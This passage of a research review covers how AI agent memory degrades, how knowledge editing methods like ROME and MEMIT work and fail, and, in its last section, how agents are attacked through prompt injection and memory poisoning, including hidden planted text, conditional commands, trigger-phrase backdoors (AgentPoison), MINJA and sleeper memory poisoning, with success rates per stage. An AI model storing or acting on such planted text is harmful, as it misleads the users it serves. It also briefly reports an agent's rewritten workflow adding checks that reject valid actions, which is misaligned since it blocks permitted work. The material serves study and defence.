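Rusu and colleagues also compared their graph with plain retrieval over the original messages. Plain retrieval correctly answered 91.1% of questions about what the assistant had said earlier, such as which hotel it had recommended, while the graph correctly answered 60.7%. A graph can record that the conversation mentioned three hotels in Nice without recording which one the assistant preferred.

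Plain retrieval also did better overall, by 53.6% to 45.4%. The graph did better only on questions about time, by 29.3% to 27.8%, a difference of two questions out of 133. The researchers used one small model, GPT-4o mini, to build every graph, and a stronger model might lose less.

Other agents keep a document of lessons and rewrite all of it after each task. Any detail the model leaves out is lost, so one bad rewrite can erase most of the notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, observed this in an agent using a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, about a paragraph, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same model scored with no notes.

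The researchers call this context collapse. It is one case, but any method that has a model rewrite its whole memory runs the same risk. Their alternative, ACE, stores lessons as separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. The model proposes additions and changes, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so a bad update can damage one entry without wiping out the rest. ACE beat the other methods in their agent tests by an average of 10.6%.

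### Good notes get worse

Rewriting notes can also do damage without making them shorter. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They had the model write general lessons from the puzzles and update them after each one, with the correct solutions available throughout. After ten rounds, it could solve only ten of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19.

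Some decline was likely by chance because the test used puzzles that the model had already solved, so the researchers repeated it ten times on a larger set of 33. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of notes and 38.5% after ten. The fall between the first and tenth rounds is the best evidence that rewriting the notes reduced accuracy, because the agent was using notes both times.

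The problem persisted with stronger models. The researchers also let a general-purpose coding agent fully control its memory, including revising and deleting notes, and tested it with four models.

| Model | No memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

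Every model improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished better than it would have without memory. An operator who stopped testing at the peak would have concluded that the memory worked.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the bad notes to three errors. The model groups problems that don't belong together, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fits its lessons too closely to a run of similar examples. A travel assistant might shorten "fares to Nice are often lower on Tuesdays in winter" to "book on Tuesdays".

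The researchers distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting in model weights, because the puzzles stayed the same and the old knowledge became distorted instead of fading. Replay works well for weights but is unlikely to help here, since the agent already had the correct solutions at every update.

Keeping the original records did help. When agents could choose whether to keep an episode, delete it or turn it into a general lesson, they mostly kept it, and they were twice as accurate as agents forced to write lessons. Agents that could only keep or delete episodes did as well as those that could also choose to write lessons.

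The same paper casts some doubt on ACE. On AppWorld, the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks with no memory, 73% with all its past logs in the context and 65% with ACE's notes. When ACE had the correct answers to learn from, it did better than the logs, reaching 76%. But with GPT-5 mini, even that version completed only 10% of tasks, compared with 14% with no memory and 23% with the logs. Keeping notes as separate entries prevents a sudden collapse, but the entries can still be wrong.

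### Skills drift as agents revise them

Agents can also store procedures, such as how to solve a type of problem or the order of steps in a job. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that revise their own notes, skills, workflows or weights. They compared ordinary updating with a version that protects what worked before.

Their clearest test of external memory used mathematics problems and a frozen model. The agent built up strategy notes on three topics, such as number theory, then continued to update them while it worked on geometry. Its average accuracy on the original topics fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but only to 83.3% when the researchers shielded notes that had repeatedly proved useful. This is weak evidence of a small effect, because the drop without shielding is about five questions in each set of 200 and the researchers used a single random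 seed.

The agent stored its skills in a bank with room for 30 entries. It learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, and dropped its least-used skills when the bank was full. Algebra skills fell out of use as new ones were added. After all three subjects, GPT-4o mini scored 82.6% on algebra with ordinary updating, compared with 84.4% when the software merged similar skills and protected useful old ones.

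Skills also changed as the agent revised them. One began as an instruction to divide a polygon into triangles and add up their areas. Its third version had six steps, including a check against a second formula. The longer version might help with a complicated shape, but it is wasted effort on a simple one.

The workflow test shows how extra steps can do harm. An agent handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and a model rewrote the agent's procedure after failures on complex tasks. The model kept adding checks, some of which rejected valid but slightly unusual actions. On simple tasks, the resulting workflow averaged 41.8% with GPT-5.1, against 52.8% for a version that reminded the model what the original workflow had done well. Both scores were measured after the rewriting, so they don't show how much either version had lost. The gap is also only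 eight tasks out of 68. The protected version did better on the complex tasks too, by 33.4% to 23.9%, so preserving old behaviour didn't prevent the agent from learning.

A test that fills the memory once and then queries it will miss this kind of drift. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces AgentMemoryBench, a continuing stream of tasks that mixes coding, web browsing, household simulations and long conversations. Its five modes measure whether the agent improves, retains what it learned, forgets, applies lessons to new cases and resolves conflicts between old and new knowledge.

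AgentMemoryBench tests an agent's memory for task lessons and user facts together, as a working assistant would need them. It reports that a single store has limits under this mixed load and proposes two stores, with a trigger that selects which one to search or update. In the travel assistant, tips on finding fares would no longer compete with the user's seat preference for a place in the search results.

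### Losing a constraint during one task

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "catastrophic forgetting" to describe an agent ignoring an instruction that is still in its context, a failure that involves neither training nor stored memory. In one example, an agent shopping for new goods sets the right filter, browses for a long time and then puts a refurbished item in the basket. If the instruction is no longer in the context because the software cut or summarised it, the paper calls the failure "memory limitation" instead.

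One study collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, and used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. Memory limitation, ignored constraints and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of the failures. On a sample of 40 failures, the language model's labels agreed well with a human expert's. But a log doesn't show whether the agent overlooked an instruction or gave it too little weight, so calling a failure "forgetting" is partly a guess about its cause.

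Forgetting in weights is a different problem, because damaged weights affect every later conversation until someone retrains or replaces the model. When an assistant ignores a constraint, its weights are intact and the instruction is still in the conversation, so repeating "no overnight flights" just before it books may be enough. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend memory systems that bring old constraints back to the model's attention.

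### Pruning a memory on purpose

If old records get in the way, an obvious response is to delete the least useful ones. Rusu and colleagues gave every item in their graph a score:

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,r + 0.25\,f + 0.20\,c + 0.20\,a$$

Here $r$ halves for every 90 days since the agent last used the item, $f$ rises with the number of uses, $c$ rises with the number of links to other items, and $a$ halves for every 1,000 conversation turns since the item was created. The software deletes anything that scores below 0.10. An item with no uses or links starts at 0.55 and falls to 0.097 after 225 days and 2,500 turns. The formula doesn't measure how much harm losing an item would do, so a passport expiry date that the user mentioned once could score as low as small talk.

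Applying the rule once to the pooled graph of 27,021 items removed 9.8% of them. The share of correct answers fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6. A second measure, which counts words shared with the reference answer, hardly changed.

Deleting these items did little harm to the answers, but the formula may not be the reason. The researchers did not compare it with deleting a tenth of the items at random. If each correct answer depended on one item, random deletion would lower accuracy by about 3 points, which is within their interval. Pruning also did not improve the answers, so it did not relieve the crowding, perhaps because the items it removed rarely competed for a place in the results. Ding and colleagues found that the harmful records are those closely related to the question, and the formula raises the score of an old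 Leeds booking each time a search returns it.

### What the original text can bring back

A system that keeps the original messages and logs can reverse several of these losses. A better search can find a message that others have crowded out. A developer can rebuild a collapsed summary, or discard a distorted lesson and write a new one from the logs. The puzzle experiment suggests that rebuilding from everything at once is safer than patching old notes. Pruned items and skills dropped from a full bank are gone unless a copy exists elsewhere. Returning to an earlier version of a skill recovers the old behaviour but also undoes any later improvements.

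Keeping an agent's conversation logs helps recover lost details only if the agent consults them routinely or a tester compares its notes with them. Otherwise, the loss may go unnoticed. An assistant that reads the note "book on Tuesdays" has no reason to look up the conversation about winter fares, and the user may never learn that a cheaper Thursday flight existed.

Keeping everything takes little extra disk space. Pruning the pooled graph saved only 42 of 441 megabytes. Reading the records is a bigger problem, because the model has to process every log placed in its context, and a long history eventually won't fit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore see raw records as a safer default for today's models but not a permanent answer, since agents will still need general lessons to make use of years of experience. A complete archive also keeps everything the user later asks the agent to forget.

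## When one fact is corrected, is everything that depends on it corrected too?

When the user tells the travel assistant that she has moved from Leeds to Lyon, the assistant needs to update more than her city. Her nearest airport, time zone and currency also change, and the assistant can work those out from the new city. Her usual train changes too, but the assistant can't work out the new one, so it should stop relying on the old answer and ask her. Its record that she has epilepsy should stay the same, because that doesn't depend on where she lives.

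In experiments on both weights and external memory, correcting a fact often changes that fact but not the facts that depend on it. For weights, even the direct correction is less reliable than early results suggested.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Suppose the company has trained its model on conversation logs, and the weights now associate the user's name with Leeds. Knowledge editing changes the weights directly, without another round of training, so that the model gives a new answer about one fact.

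The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the name, which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored the original internal states one at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the end of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the layers' feed-forward blocks.

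ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a block as a lookup table. A key $k$ is a vector that stands for the subject, and $Wk$ is the value that later layers use to produce the answer. For the edit, ROME gets the key $k_*$ by averaging the matrix's input over short texts that end with the user's name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Lyon", and changes the matrix to

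$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired value and the current one. $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. Of all the matrices that map $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, the new one changes the values of other keys least. "Rank-one" means that the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

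MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME makes the new fact fit exactly, while MEMIT fits the old and new facts together as closely as possible. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. Meng and colleagues used it to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The model then gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they made the same edits one after another with ROME, the model gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the prompts and got 0.9% of the unrelated facts right.

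AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, puts a stricter limit on the damage. Let $K_0$ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of the facts to keep. AlphaEdit multiplies the proposed change $\Delta$ by a projection $P$, which removes every part of the change that would act on those keys:

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Given the three facts it can't fit all at once, the two-weight model shows how the methods differ. Its weights start at (1, 1), which correctly give 2 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 1). The new fact is that the input (1, 0) should give 3.

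| Method | Weights after the edit | New fact (should be 3) | First old fact (should be 2) | Second old fact (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| MEMIT, weighting all facts equally | (2.33, 0.33) | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| AlphaEdit | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

ROME gets the new fact right but introduces errors in both old ones, and MEMIT spreads the error evenly. AlphaEdit changes nothing, because any change to the weights would disturb an old fact. A real matrix has thousands of dimensions and therefore much more room, but it rarely has directions that old facts don't use at all. AlphaEdit's protection is therefore approximate, because Fang and colleagues allow changes in directions that old facts use very little, and because they estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which can't cover everything a model has learned.

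### Ripple effects

These formulas don't account for the consequences of the new fact. ROME and MEMIT are designed to keep every other answer the same, even those that should change, and AlphaEdit enforces this more strictly.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects". If an edit gives a country a new president, for example, the answer to "Where was the president born?" should change too. They built a benchmark called RippleEdits and found that prominent editing methods often failed to make these related changes. Their test was fairly easy, since they made one edit at a time and followed its consequences for at most two steps.

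An edit also works in only one direction. If ROME changes a model's answer to "Where does this customer live?" from Leeds to another city, the model may still include her when someone asks which customers live in Leeds. Correcting that takes a separate edit.

ROME's design also suggests how an edit could change too much. The key stands for the user's name. When her name comes first in a sentence, the model computes the key before it reads whether the sentence is about her city or her health, so the new value feeds into both answers. The search for $v_*$ includes a penalty for changing how the model completes "[name] is a", which helps to preserve its general description of her. But the method doesn't check whether the edit changes the model's answers about her epilepsy.

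*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" for this unwanted kind of change, and attributes it mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations of different facts. Facts with similar representations don't necessarily depend on each other, so an edit could disturb what the model knows about the user's health without correcting her airport.

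Some newer methods try to change the dependent facts too. ChainEdit (2025) follows chains of logical rules from the edited fact to others, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) optimises an edit together with its neighbouring facts. These methods need a way to identify which facts depend on the edited one, and the model's weights contain no list of them.

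### Collapse after many edits

A travel company with thousands of customers would need to make corrections every day. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. At first, the models slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then a single edit made the model forget almost all the earlier edits, lose the ability to do the language tasks, and stop taking in new facts reliably. This happened as early as the 100th edit in some runs and as late as the 1,000th in others.

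The researchers call these disabling edits. Each one did the same damage as the first edit to an untouched model, and it moved the edited layer about 400 times as far as a normal edit. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted longer, for about 1,400 edits, and the edit that finally broke it was harmless when made first. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that a model's layers learn to work together during training, and repeated edits change one or a few layers until the unchanged ones can no longer use their output.

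ROME's original code computed its keys inconsistently, which may account for some of these failures. But Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a corrected version in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, and after 1,000 edits in a row their models answered about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly.

After 1,000 edits, the six methods tested got an average of about 10% of the edited questions right. The best, a form of fine-tuning, got 40.5% right but preserved only about 9% of the models' answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2% of the edited questions right. With GRACE, the assistant would probably keep booking from Leeds, while fine-tuning might teach it about Lyon but would change most of its unrelated answers.

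### Generous scoring

Yang and colleagues also found that single edits work much less well than researchers had reported. Earlier work put success at about 96%. When Yang's team edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers, one edit at a time, it answered 38.5% of those questions correctly on average. Most of the difference came from how the answers were scored.

The earlier tests used teacher forcing, which checks each word the model predicts but replaces any wrong word with the correct one before the model predicts the next. A real conversation has no such corrections. The tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that stops after "April 1st" marks this as correct. ROME's success rate on Llama-3-8b, measured with realistic prompts and no teacher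 forcing, fell from 78.3% to 55.6% when the researchers let the model finish its answers.

A correction can also fail to carry over when the same fact is worded differently. Gupta and colleagues edited facts phrased as questions, then tested the model by having it complete sentences about them. In about 70% of cases where the edit had worked, the model didn't complete the sentence with the new answer. For instance, after an edit giving Martha Neumark's year of birth as 1904, GPT-2 XL completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

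AlphaEdit is the strongest attempt to prevent collapse. After 2,000 edits in a row to Llama 3 8B, it scored 98.9% on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, where MEMIT scored 65.7%. However, according to Gupta and colleagues, the usual CounterFact measure counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model can therefore pass without ever producing the new answer in conversation. The model's score for leaving similar facts alone fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% afterward, despite AlphaEdit's projection. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claims made for it.

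Yang and colleagues didn't test ripple effects either, so even the 38.5% measures only whether the model learned the new fact. They also left out methods that put the new fact into the model's context, as an external memory does, though they acknowledge that these methods may do better at answering questions.

### Dependent facts in external memory

Changing a user's city in an external memory leaves the separate records of her epilepsy and her home airport unchanged. The epilepsy record doesn't depend on the city, but the home airport may now be wrong.

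*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) used 100 simulated conversation histories about personal life and software projects to test whether memory systems carry a change through to the facts that depend on it. In the Cascade task, the user states a rule in advance and later reports the change that triggers it. For example, she might say, "If I move to Lyon, my usual train will be the TGV to Paris", and later mention that she has moved. The assistant should then give the TGV to Paris as her usual train. In the Absence task, she says only that her usual train depends on where she lives, so after the move the assistant should say that it no longer knows which train she takes. A system gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change.

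The table gives the percentage of questions that each system answered correctly with GPT-4.1 mini. In the "History" task, the system must list all the past values of a fact in order. Graphiti is the open-source engine behind Zep, and Karpathy Wiki compiles daily logs into articles.

| System | Exact recall | History | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 100 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
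| Vector search | 96 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 67 | 43 | 3 | 0 |
| Graphiti | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One file of notes | 94 | 77 | 5 | 5 |
| Karpathy Wiki | 11 | 27 | 1 | 2 |
| No memory system, whole history in context | 100 | 69 | 3 | 4 |

Jung and colleagues reported at the machine learning conference ICML that the six memory systems averaged 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence. The model did no better when it could read everything (last row), which suggests that the memory systems weren't the only problem. The questions do have answers, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across the benchmark's six tasks when the researchers gave it only the relevant facts.

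Jung and colleagues traced one example through each system to find out where the information got lost. Graphiti had stored the rule, the old value and the change, but its search returned only the rule and the old value. Karpathy Wiki had the change in its daily log but answered from an article that didn't mention it. With Mem0 and vector search, the model received the change but still gave the old answer.

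Improving the prompts for storing and searching, lengthening the list of search results and reducing the amount of irrelevant conversation did not solve the problem. Instructing the model to find the rule, check whether its trigger had occurred and then answer raised vector search's scores to 34% on Cascade and 41% on Absence. But those instructions tell the model the method that the benchmark is testing, and when the researchers applied them to every question, exact recall fell from 95% to 55%.

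The best result, 32% on Cascade and 59% on Absence, came from having Claude Opus 4.7 maintain the file of notes. When it stored a fact, it also noted what the fact depended on. When a change arrived, it looked for those notes and wrote in the new value, so a later search could find "usual train: TGV to Paris" directly. This cost about 70 times as much as using GPT-4.1 mini. The same model did not help Mem0 or Graphiti, because both break conversations into short facts and lose the wording that links one fact to another.

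Most users never state such rules. Jung and colleagues did not test dependencies that a system has to infer from general knowledge, such as the link between a city and its airport. The airport may be easier for a model to correct, because its general knowledge already includes which airport serves Lyon. But the model may also fail to check the stored airport, because no record marks it as dependent on the city.

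### Combining facts and dropping old ones

FactConsolidation tests a similar ability by asking questions that depend on updated facts. Hu, Wang and McAuley included it in MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026). FactConsolidation's questions come from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing edits to weights. A single-hop question, such as where the user lives, asks for the updated fact. A multi-hop question, such as which region she lives in, requires combining the updated fact with another one.

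Yang ran 400 of these questions on six memory systems, some of them his own. The systems answered all of the single-hop questions correctly but only 17% to 37% of the multi-hop ones, so a benchmark with only single-hop questions would have missed the problem. Versions that used a language model to choose which stored facts to change scored exactly the same as versions without one. The systems appear to have replaced the right facts but been unable to combine them.

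An assistant can also find the new fact and still use the old one alongside it. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced a benchmark called Memora with a score that penalises this:

$$\text{FAMA}=\max\big(0,\ \text{MPA}-\lambda(1-\text{FAA})\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}}+N_{\text{forget}}}$$

MPA is the share of required current facts that appear in the answer, and FAA is the share of outdated facts that the answer leaves out. $N_{\text{presence}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ are the numbers of required current facts and outdated facts. Suppose a travel plan should mention Lyon's airport, an aisle seat and a daytime flight, and should not mention Leeds Bradford. A plan that mentions all four gets $1-\frac14=0.75$, which seems high for a plan that offers the user a departure from the wrong country.

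Memora simulates up to three months of conversations with ten users, and over a third of the changes to what the assistant should remember are updates or deletions. Uddin and colleagues tested six memory agents, all using GPT-4o mini to write their answers. Across three tasks worth a combined 300 points, the agents lost an average of 18.2 points to outdated facts after a week of conversations and 29.5 after three months. In a sample of 25 bad recommendations, 16 came from failing to drop an old preference. One user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent recommended a historical biography.

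Models that read the conversation directly, without a memory system, lost fewer points as the history grew. But this was because the history no longer fit in their context, so they missed old and new facts alike. A low penalty can therefore mean that a system remembers very little.

Newer models have not obviously solved this. *When Memory Spans Months*, from Genies, the company behind Memora, reports a test of four newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, on one simulated user. After three months of conversations, the models scored between 13 and 25 out of 100 on remembering, and almost always zero on questions that required combining facts. They worked without a memory system, so the test doesn't show how well they would maintain one.

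### Overwriting against keeping dates

When a fact changes, a memory system can overwrite the old value or keep it with the dates when it was true. Overwriting a user's old address, "Leeds", removes it from that record but also loses the history. If the user wrote "I'm in Lyon this week" and the assistant mistook the visit for a move, overwriting deletes the correct address.

Keeping dates avoids both problems, but every search then has to separate current records from expired ones, and anyone who probes for the old address can still find it.

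There is little direct evidence about which works better. Yang describes Zep's dated records but does not test them. Jung and colleagues tested Mem0 and Graphiti, but Graphiti failed even at exact recall, so we can't infer much from its low scores about whether dates help. Memora offers an indirect comparison. After three months, A-MEM, which has no step for removing notes, lost 37.9 points to outdated facts, while Mem0 lost 12.3. But A-MEM remembered so much more that it still scored higher, 80.7 to 60.4. The two systems differ in many other ways, and a harsher penalty for outdated facts could reverse their order.

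For a home address, keeping dates still seems better than overwriting the old value. In MEME, when Claude Opus 4.7 maintained the file of notes, it scored 20% on the history task, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same conversations, probably because Opus wrote new values over old ones.

Neither approach corrects the airport. Zep and Mem0's original design both change a stored fact when a new one contradicts it. "I've moved to Lyon" contradicts "lives in Leeds" but not "home airport: Leeds Bradford", so a system that records dates would still list that airport as current.

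One solution is to store only the city and look up the airport whenever the user wants a flight. This works for anything the assistant can derive from general knowledge, such as the time zone or the currency, but not for the user's usual train, or for the airport if she has said she prefers Manchester Airport because it has more direct flights.

For facts like these, Jung and colleagues recommend that systems store dependencies explicitly and follow them as soon as they receive an update. When the city changes, the software could mark the train and the airport as uncertain without working out their new values, so that the assistant asks the user before booking.

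How well this works depends on which links the system records. The user's epilepsy doesn't depend on her city, but her neurologist's address probably does. If the assistant has stored both in a single note, marking the note as uncertain would also cast doubt on her epilepsy, which is the reason she can't take overnight flights.

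## How does false information get into an agent's memory?

The user herself told the travel assistant about her move to Lyon, and that update is true. But the assistant also saves things it reads elsewhere, such as the line a stranger planted on a hotel page about a false booking provider.

If the assistant follows that line while it is still working on the hotels, the attack is a prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The effect usually ends with the session, when the page drops out of the context. If the assistant saves the line, the attack is memory poisoning, and the assistant may recommend the false provider in August, when a flight is cancelled and the user needs a new one quickly. The security company Forcepoint has described almost the same case, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering'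 fake facts* (2026). In Forcepoint's scenario, the planted text is too small for a person to notice, and the assistant passes on the false provider's name a month later.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that an ordinary prompt injection has to be in the context each time it takes effect, while poisoned information has to be written to memory only once. The agent is also likely to trust a saved line more than the web page it came from, because the line is now in the agent's own memory and usually carries no record of its source.

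### Written, retrieved and acted on

A poisoned memory does harm only if the agent stores it, a later search returns it, and the model then acts on it:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(\text{written})\times\Pr(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times\Pr(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Suppose the assistant stores the false provider 90% of the time. If its search then returns the false provider for half of the user's booking requests, and the model follows it in 40% of those cases, 18% of her requests go wrong, which is a fifth of the write rate.

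Published rates are easy to misread because researchers use the same terms for different stages. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful when the false item reaches the memory, and their "retrieval success rate" measures whether the item later changed what the agent did. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, use "retrieval success" to mean that a search returned the item, whatever the agent did next.

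### Why an agent saves what a stranger wrote

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which an agent writes to its long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction.** The agent reads an instruction to remember something and stores it as told, even if the instruction came from a web page.
- **Standing policy.** The agent's own instructions tell it to save useful information, and it judges that something it has read qualifies.
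- **Compaction.** When the context fills up or the session ends, the agent condenses the session into memory, and the planted text can go in with the rest.
- **Experience to procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent turns the steps it took into a reusable skill, including any step that an attacker introduced.

Researchers trace the danger to nine weaknesses, two of which are in the model. The model processes instructions and data as a single stream of text, so it can't reliably tell a command from material it is only supposed to read. When the context contains several sources, it also loses track of which one a statement came from.

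False information can also get into memory because of the prompts developers write. Their rules about what to save are often vague, and their compaction prompts seldom include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

The other five are in the software around the model. Items chosen for memory are usually saved without a check. The user's messages, web pages, tool results and old memories all share one context. Outside text takes up room in that context, so whoever writes it can influence when compaction happens. Agents that create skills save them without inspection. Agents that refine their skills automatically treat every error-free run as proof that the steps are sound, so a planted step becomes more established with use.

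Dash and colleagues used these weaknesses to define six classes of attack. They tested the attacks on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with 3,240 cases in areas such as email, web browsing and running code. The table gives the percentage of attacks that reached the memory and, of those, the percentage that changed the agent's response to a related request in a later session.

| Attack class | What the agent reads | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: then acted on | Hermes: written | Hermes: then acted on |
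|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Conditional command | An instruction that waits for an ordinary reply from the user | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repetition | One claim repeated until it seems important enough to keep | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| False fact | A plausible fact or policy, with no instruction | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
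| False precedent | An invented record of a task that went well | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Planted skill step | A task with a harmful step, which the agent saves as a skill | n/a | n/a | 58.3 | 61.7 |

On OpenClaw, conditional commands reached the memory almost four times as often as explicit ones, but the two kinds changed what the agent later did at similar rates, about 9% and 8%. These rates are the share of commands that reached the memory multiplied by the share of stored commands that changed the agent's behavior. On Hermes, the same calculation gives 71% for conditional commands and 37% for explicit ones.

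Hermes saves more freely than OpenClaw and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also puts its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw sees a memory only if it searches for it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviors that help an agent with long jobs also make it easier to poison. That is plausible, though two agents are too few to show which behavior matters most.

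The researchers acknowledge other limits to the test. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, the planted text was supplied alongside the user's request, in a block labelled as untrusted, rather than fetched by the agent with a tool. Agents in ordinary use could do better or worse.

### How much access does the attacker need?

Early attacks assumed the attacker had a lot of access. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues placed invented examples of past work directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base. When a later request contained a trigger phrase, the agent retrieved those examples and copied them. The researchers attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handles medical records.

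The poisoned examples for the driving agent kept their original recorded actions. An example might show a car stopping where it should, with the trigger phrase added to the description of the scene. The agent could then associate the phrase with stopping. Someone who reviewed the examples for wrong decisions would not find any. However, the attacker has to write to the agent's memory directly, which few outsiders can do, and also get the trigger into a later request.

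In 2025, Dong, Xu and colleagues introduced MINJA, an attack that requires only ordinary queries, not direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker talks to the agent as a user and leads it to store misleading examples. This can harm other users only if they share a memory with the attacker. TechRadar reports that MINJA got its examples stored more than 95% of the time and succeeded overall more than 70% of the time on three models, including GPT-4o mini. It adds that later researchers considered the test conditions idealised.

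Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, assume an attacker with even less access. The attacker can't talk to the assistant or see its memory, and controls only a document, web page or code repository that the user asks the assistant to read. The attacker tries to plant a false memory about the user that has no effect until a relevant request arrives. The researchers call this attack sleeper memory poisoning.

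The researchers paired false memories with realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, to make 700 test cases. Of these, 500 were meant to change the assistant's opinions or recommendations, and 200 were meant to change its actions. Every case used the same attack text, which a language model had improved by trial and error.

When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it stored 99.8% of the false memories about opinions and recommendations and 91.5% of those about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. When a separate program decided what to save, GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%. A cruder attack, which put the false memory in a fake customer review, worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time for opinions and recommendations.

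The researchers tested the later stages separately because a model that rarely stored false memories would otherwise provide too few cases. They put false memories in a store with genuine ones and began a new session without the original document. The search returned the false memory at least 90% of the time when the user's request was related to it, and 3% to 18% of the time when the request was unrelated.

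In *Hidden in Memory*, when a related request retrieved a false memory about actions, the agent did what the attacker wanted in between 60% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). For opinions and recommendations, the range was 42% to 85%. The conference abstract gives the 60% to 89% range as a share of all successfully written memories, but in the results table it is a share of those that were both written and retrieved into the model's context.

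In tests on opinions and recommendations, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories. The search returned 92% of the stored memories for related requests, and the model used 54% of those, so about 50% made it through all three stages. Across all six models, Pulipaka and colleagues found overall success rates of 41.0% to 73.9% for opinions and recommendations, and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. With unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%.

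Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks on its actions mainly at the first stage, by storing few false memories. It acted on most of those it retrieved, but multiplying the success rates for each stage gives an overall rate below 4%. A developer who used the same model with a less cautious process for storing memories could lose most of that protection.

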